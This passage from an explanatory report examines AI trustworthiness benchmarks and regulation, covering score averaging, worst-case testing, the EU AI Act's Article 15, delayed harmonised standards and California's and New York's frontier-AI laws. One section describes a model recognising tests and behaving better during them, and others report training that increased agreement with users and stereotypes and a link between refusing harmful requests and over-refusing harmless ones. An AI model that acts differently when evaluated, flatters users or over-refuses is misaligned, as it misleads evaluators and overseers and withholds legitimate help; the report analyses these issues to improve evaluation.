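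Li and colleagues suggest that the training made the models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain the result for stereotypes. The same tendency might explain part of the improvement in ethics. The ethics test asks whether an action is against human morality, and every action in it is wrong, so a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score. That model would also agree with every stereotype. The two results may therefore reflect a single change in behaviour that improves the ethics score but makes the stereotype result much worse.

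The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the training data were not designed to improve all five aspects. Developers can add data to address bias or privacy, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial models. The experiment does show that training a model to give answers people prefer does not always improve every element of trustworthiness. Desai and colleagues also found that, among their 53 models, those better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked dangerous.

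### What an average can hide

Because the elements can conflict, the way a suite combines their scores matters. An average can hide a very bad result, as with the lender's C for fairness under VDE's scheme, and it can also rank the wrong model first. Suppose the lender wants a chatbot for its customers and scores two models out of 100 on each of five elements. The privacy score is the percentage of attempts in which testers failed to extract another customer's details.

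| Element | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 95 | 78 |
| Security | 95 | 78 |
| Fairness | 95 | 78 |
| Transparency | 95 | 78 |
| Privacy | 20 | 78 |
| **Average** | **80** | **78** |

Model X has the better average, but it gave away customers' details in 80 of every 100 attempts, so no lender could use it, however fair or robust it was. If the lender required a score of at least 70 on every element, only Model Y would pass.

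In COMPL-AI's results, all 12 models scored 0 for traceability because none came with a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets software recognise generated text. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.89, 0.98 and 0.97 on the other three measured parts of transparency, so its average for that principle was 0.71. Averaging that with its scores on four other principles gave it 0.84 overall, the highest of any model. Traceability was a quarter of one principle out of five, so scoring 0 instead of 1 lowered a model's overall score by only 0.05. Guldimann and colleagues chose simple averages because the EU AI Act doesn't rank its requirements. But a company can't make up for breaking one legal duty by doing especially well on another, even if the two are equally important.

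Averages over many versions of the same question can hide failures too. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items about serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated work setting. Counting only a model's worst response to each item, instead of averaging its responses, lowered its score by 14 to 37 points.

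Part of that drop would occur even if no particular wording were a weak point. If a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of responding safely to each version of an item, its average score is 90. But it responds safely to all five versions only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score is 59. The average is more useful for describing what happens to someone who asks once, while the worst case is closer to what a determined attacker can achieve by rewording the request.

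Emmerson and colleagues built a public dashboard that lets people switch between the two figures. Of 21 volunteers who tried it, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the researchers didn't check the volunteers' understanding, but the result suggests that a score's limits are harder to explain than its meaning.

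Requiring a minimum score on every element also has a drawback, because a model can then be rejected over a single benchmark. A lender that had to reject any model with a low BBQ score might mistake weak reasoning for prejudice. And a minimum for privacy has no effect if every model scores 1.00. Minimum scores therefore require more confidence in the individual tests than averages do.

### When a model recognises the test

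A test result supports a prediction about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Volkswagen deliberately designed its emissions software to make cars pollute less during tests than on the road. A language model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, since test questions often have an artificial style, and it may then behave better when it recognises a test.

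Suppose the lender's chatbot would reveal private details in 5 per cent of the real conversations where someone tries to get them. It identifies 80 per cent of the test conversations as tests and reveals nothing in those. Testers will then measure a leak rate of 1 per cent, a fifth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

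This weakens good results more than bad ones. If the chatbot reveals private details even though it has recognised the test, the lender has found a real fault. If it reveals none, the lender needs other evidence, such as monitoring of real conversations or tests that closely resemble them.

### What imperfect scores are still good for

A flawed benchmark can still help a developer compare two versions of a model, provided that its flaws affect both versions equally. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high can still show whether someone has gained weight. In the study by Li and colleagues, agreement with prejudiced statements on a stereotype test more than doubled after training. Whatever the test measures exactly, a developer who saw that increase would have good reason to investigate before releasing the model.

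Comparisons between different companies' models are less reliable, because one company may have trained on the test questions and another may not. Small differences can also be due to chance, and most of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review reported no statistical test to check for this.

Scores are more useful for finding problems than for certifying that there are none. If a score falls sharply after an update, the developer knows where to look. A high score shows that one set of tests didn't find a problem, which is more reassuring if the tests were difficult, new to the model and similar to its actual work.

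### Proposals for better tests

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the concept precisely, test its parts separately, and check whether unrelated difficulties affect the results. For example, a model may know the answer but fail to put it in the required format. Desai and colleagues have published their models' scores so that anyone with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles. This comparison could show, with fairly little effort, whether a new "fairness" benchmark mostly measures reasoning.

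The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. Tiedrich (2026) cites this finding in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which was published on the OECD's AI policy site but is not an official OECD position. Tiedrich blames inflated test results and test conditions that differ from real ones, and argues that better evaluation would help organisations decide where AI is reliable enough to use. It could also lower their costs and give policymakers firmer evidence.

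NIST has started to address the leakage of test questions. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so a good result is less likely to come from memorised answers.

But secret questions make it harder for outsiders to judge a test. Desai and colleagues could explain the odd results for BBQ because they could read its questions. When the questions are unpublished, the public has to rely on NIST to check that a test measures the right thing. NIST could help by publishing its definitions, scoring rules and a few sample questions. It may also have to replace the questions regularly if it sends them to models on the developers' own computers, where they could be recorded.

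Generating new questions, as TrustGen does, or rewording old ones avoids some of this secrecy but can change what the test measures. A person who compared a sample of Emmerson and colleagues' altered items with the originals found that 83 per cent still tested the same harm. A model's score on the rest could change for reasons unrelated to the original risk.

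## How does the law use the two levels?

The EU's AI Act creates legal duties on accuracy, robustness and other technical elements, but it contains almost no metrics or thresholds. A company doesn't break any law just by getting a poor benchmark score. Legislators left most of the detail to technical standards, which private organisations write at the European Commission's request.

### Requirements in the law, detail in the standards

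The Act's strictest rules, apart from its outright bans, apply to "high-risk" AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring for loans as an example, so the rules would cover the lender's model. Whoever puts such a system on the market must manage its risks, check its data, keep records, inform users, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. These duties resemble most of the seven requirements in the 2019 EU guidelines, but none covers societal and environmental well-being.

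This division of labour is older than AI. In a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explains that since 1985, EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21.
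2. Experts appointed by the national bodies write a draft. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.
3. The national bodies collect public comments, and the experts revise the draft.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard fits the law and the original request.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, anyone who follows the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a lender that uses its own methods has to show that they satisfy the law. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, which gives the people who write it a lot of influence over what the law means in practice.

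### What does Article 15 require?

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is one of the Act's most technical articles. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in it, six of which address risks specific to AI. It counts 16 requirements in Article 13, on transparency, but only two address such risks. The table goes through Article 15's five paragraphs.

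| Paragraph | What it requires | What it leaves open for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Whether 90 per cent accuracy is appropriate |
| 2 | The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement | Which ones to use in the meantime |
| 3 | The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it | Whether to report overall accuracy or, say, the share of good payers approved |
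| 4 | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must not reinforce its own bias as it learns | How much accuracy or money to give up for resilience |
| 5 | The system must resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses, for example with poisoned data or altered inputs | Which attacks to test, and how many may succeed |

The rule about learning systems in paragraph 4 would matter to a lender that keeps retraining its model. If the model wrongly refuses most self-employed applicants, the lender gets little new data that could correct the mistake, and the model may keep refusing them.

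Article 15 also separates robustness from security differently than the 2019 guidelines, which treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Act puts errors and faults under robustness and deliberate attacks mainly under cybersecurity. Researchers don't always follow this usage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, discusses Article 15 using "robustness" to mean a system's ability to keep working as intended when people try to bypass its safeguards. A supplier that promises "robustness under Article 15" should therefore state which paragraph it means.

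The word "appropriate" allows a lender to weigh benefits against drawbacks, whereas "as resilient as possible", taken literally, doesn't. Making the loan model more resilient may lower its ordinary accuracy, and the Act requires both without ranking them. "Possible" can sensibly be read as "possible without making the system useless", but the Act doesn't define that limit.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise these provisions for setting only general objectives, without parameters, metrics or thresholds. They argue that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system, so a test has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. The choice of aspect depends on which errors do the most harm. A video filter for children, for example, should hardly ever let a harmful video through, even if it blocks some harmless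 ones. Users of a shoplifting detector may accept false alerts if it catches most thieves. The choice of changes depends on the use, the data and the type of model.

Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both surgical robots and loan models, because a single threshold would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will be much more specific, because they are also meant to apply to every sector. A technical report on neural networks that CEN and CENELEC have already adopted defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do. Tamponi and colleagues suggest general standards for shared terms, separate standards for particular fields, and a public collection of tests that developers can add to. For the lender, a credit-scoring standard could specify realistic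 changes, such as a recession or misreported income.

In the meantime, researchers have tried to match Article 15 to existing tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists several, including stress testing with extreme cases, checks for changes in the incoming data, and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately introduce faults into a realistic copy of the system. These methods are useful, but none comes with a pass mark. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question about which numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness, but for now developers have to choose that threshold themselves.

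### How one standard became four parts

The standard that was supposed to fill much of this gap is the "AI trustworthiness framework", or prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). It seems to have begun as a single document, since ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, still lists the first part under the plain number 18229. The entry describes "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning general requirements for every sector, with a method for adapting them to particular applications. That would have put the standard at about the same level as the law it was meant to explain.

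By December 2025, JTC 21 was working on two parts. One covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other covered accuracy and robustness. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reported that the two drafts would go out for public comment on 23 January and 11 February 2026. Instead, the committee divided the material again, this time by element:

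- **Part 1, logging:** the draft for public comment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated May 2026.
- **Part 2, transparency:** a summary appears in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, on a website that follows standards work.
- **Part 3, human oversight:** DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry, from the German standards body, gives 29 May 2026 as the start of the project and September as the date of the draft.
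- **Part 4, accuracy:** StandICT.eu describes a draft on this element alone.

The descriptions of the new parts no longer include the words "high-level" or the method for adapting the requirements. Each part provides terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for one element. In February 2025, the Commission had reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their structure, scope and level of technical detail. This criticism may have contributed to the split.

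None of these four parts is dedicated to robustness. ISS still lists the older Part 2, which covered accuracy and robustness together, but the new Part 4 is described as covering only accuracy. The committee may add another part or deal with robustness in a different standard. It can't drop the subject, because the Commission's request covers Articles 10 to 15. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, but it would be of little help to a lender whose model is a points table or a set of decision trees.

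### What detail looks like in the logging draft

Logging shows how much a standard can add to a legal requirement. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and states what the records are for. The draft standard defines a class of events for each purpose. The last column of the table contains invented examples for the loan model.

| Purpose in the Act | Events in the draft | Possible log entry |
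|---|---|---|
| Identify situations in which the system may present a risk | Events that help people analyse hazardous situations | The software can't read the income on a new type of payslip |
| Identify substantial modifications | Events that indicate a possible substantial modification | The lender installs a retrained model |
| Monitor the system after its release | Events for post-market monitoring | The approval rate in group B falls below its usual range |
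| Help the organisation using the system to monitor it | Events that support this monitoring | A clerk overrules the model |

Other clauses cover how to choose the events, how to keep reassessing that choice, how long to store the logs, and how to protect them and people's privacy. Logs for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, must also record the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the results. An annex links the draft's clauses to the Act's requirements.

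An engineer could do much more with this than with the principle of accountability, or even with Article 12 alone. But the draft leaves some decisions to the developer. It includes rules for working out which events to log, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a hazard. Its headings mention risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so discrimination by a loan model should count. The lender still has to decide how large a change in group B's approval rate is worth recording.

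The logging draft also relies on three other standards, which cover quality management, risk management and the technical format of logs. A delay to any of these could also delay the logging standard. However, the legislators could set numbers in the Act itself, which generally requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months.

### Missed deadlines and postponed rules

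The standards are very late. The table combines the history in *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, with the meeting reports in ETUC's newsletter.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After CEN and CENELEC miss this deadline, the Commission extends it to August, and they miss that too |
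| November 2025 | The Commission proposes that the high-risk rules should start to apply once standards and other support are available |
| May 2026 | The Parliament and the Council adopt Regulation 2026/1744, which postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules begin to apply to listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring |
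| 2 August 2028 | The rules begin to apply to high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate |

At a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025, Commission representatives blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical experts. Disagreement probably added to the delay, since the risk management group alone was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. The Commission had also found that the cybersecurity draft needed many improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity, and its drafters were rewriting it.

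By late October 2026, only one standard had appeared in the Official Journal: EN 18286, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so it deals mainly with governance elements. A lender that follows it can rely on the presumption for its quality management system, but not for the accuracy or robustness of its model.

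The Commission judged the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for this purpose because it had basic differences from the AI Act in what "risk" meant and what the management system was for. In ISO's general vocabulary, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which may include a company's own. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under ISO's definition, a lender could manage the risk of bad debts very well and still neglect the people it wrongly denies loans.

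The postponement gives CEN and CENELEC more time, but the new dates are fixed. If there is still no harmonised standard for robustness in December 2027, the lender will have to comply with Article 15 without one. By October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for developers of general-purpose models, including large language models. It refers them instead to a Code of Practice, which doesn't provide a presumption of conformity.

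### Who should make the value choices?

Critics object that this arrangement lets private organisations make decisions that belong to elected legislators. For example, a standard that required equal approval rates for good payers would settle the lender's dispute with its critics for the whole EU. Leaving the definition of fairness to each company would also be a decision. According to ETUC's newsletter, the planned standard on bias covers, among other things, bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the lender's specification mentions only good payers, the difference in overall approval rates might not count as unwanted bias.

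Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions. When opening the inquiry, the Ombudsman recounted the group's argument that large technology companies dominated the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings.

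The legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In March 2024, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards, even though they are copyrighted, as Euronews (2024) reported. The group concluded that if the standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them.

The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment doesn't apply to drafts or minutes. It also defended the system more generally:

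- Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes expertise that industry has, and companies are the main users of the result.
- In a survey of JTC 21, more than half of the experts represented civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent.
- Anyone can comment on a draft during the public consultation.
- The Commission reviews every standard before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

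These safeguards are substantial, but the survey doesn't fully resolve the complaint. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and outsiders can't check because affiliations aren't public. The committee's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing each other's identities. Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses take part with EU funding, but the Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part make it harder for such groups to contribute to international standards.

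The Commission's review also has a gap. Its officials check that a standard fits the law, but the Commission says that if it does, the Commission may not interfere with the technical content. An allowed difference of three percentage points between groups looks like technical content, but it determines how unequally a lender may treat people. The reviewers' checklist makes this harder to resolve, because under it standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is difficult to see how anyone could specify an "appropriate" level of accuracy and meet both conditions.

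The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the standards was meaningful. But she stressed that transparency matters whenever measures with such a large role in applying EU law are being designed. Her office's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), presents the outcome as a request to the Commission, though the Commission doesn't have to follow her suggestions.

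Earlier in the inquiry, Anjinho had pointed out in a letter that the court hadn't decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). That question remains open after her decision.

The best defence of the standards is that the alternatives also have problems. Legislators would struggle to write and update tests for every kind of AI system. Without standards, each lender would choose its own fairness measure and threshold, with even less public scrutiny than JTC 21 receives. The Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, which would make a public institution responsible for the choices. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it wasn't planning to do this, but would reconsider if the finished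 standards proved inadequate. A reasonable compromise would be for the experts to design the tests, while the Commission or the legislators openly decide the few thresholds that determine who bears the harm.

### California and New York take another route

Two American state laws avoid having to define each technical element. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both concern developers of the most powerful AI models, and their main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law covers the lender's model, which is high-risk in the EU.

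SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the risks, how it protects the model from theft, and how it takes national and international standards into account. The law doesn't set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities or require a particular score on any test.

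Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The AI Act requires incident reporting too, so the laws differ mainly in what a company has to achieve before an incident. Under Article 15, a regulator can argue that a system isn't robust enough, whereas under SB 53 it would mainly ask whether the company published an adequate framework, described its practices honestly and did what it had promised.

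The American approach relies on governance elements, so it can work before anyone agrees on how to measure robustness. California was able to start enforcing its law while the EU was still waiting for standards. The drawback is that companies set many of their own limits. A company whose framework covers the required subjects but allows a fairly high risk can comply by following it. Publishing these frameworks at least lets researchers, customers and competitors compare companies' limits, and gives legislators evidence if they later decide to set a minimum.
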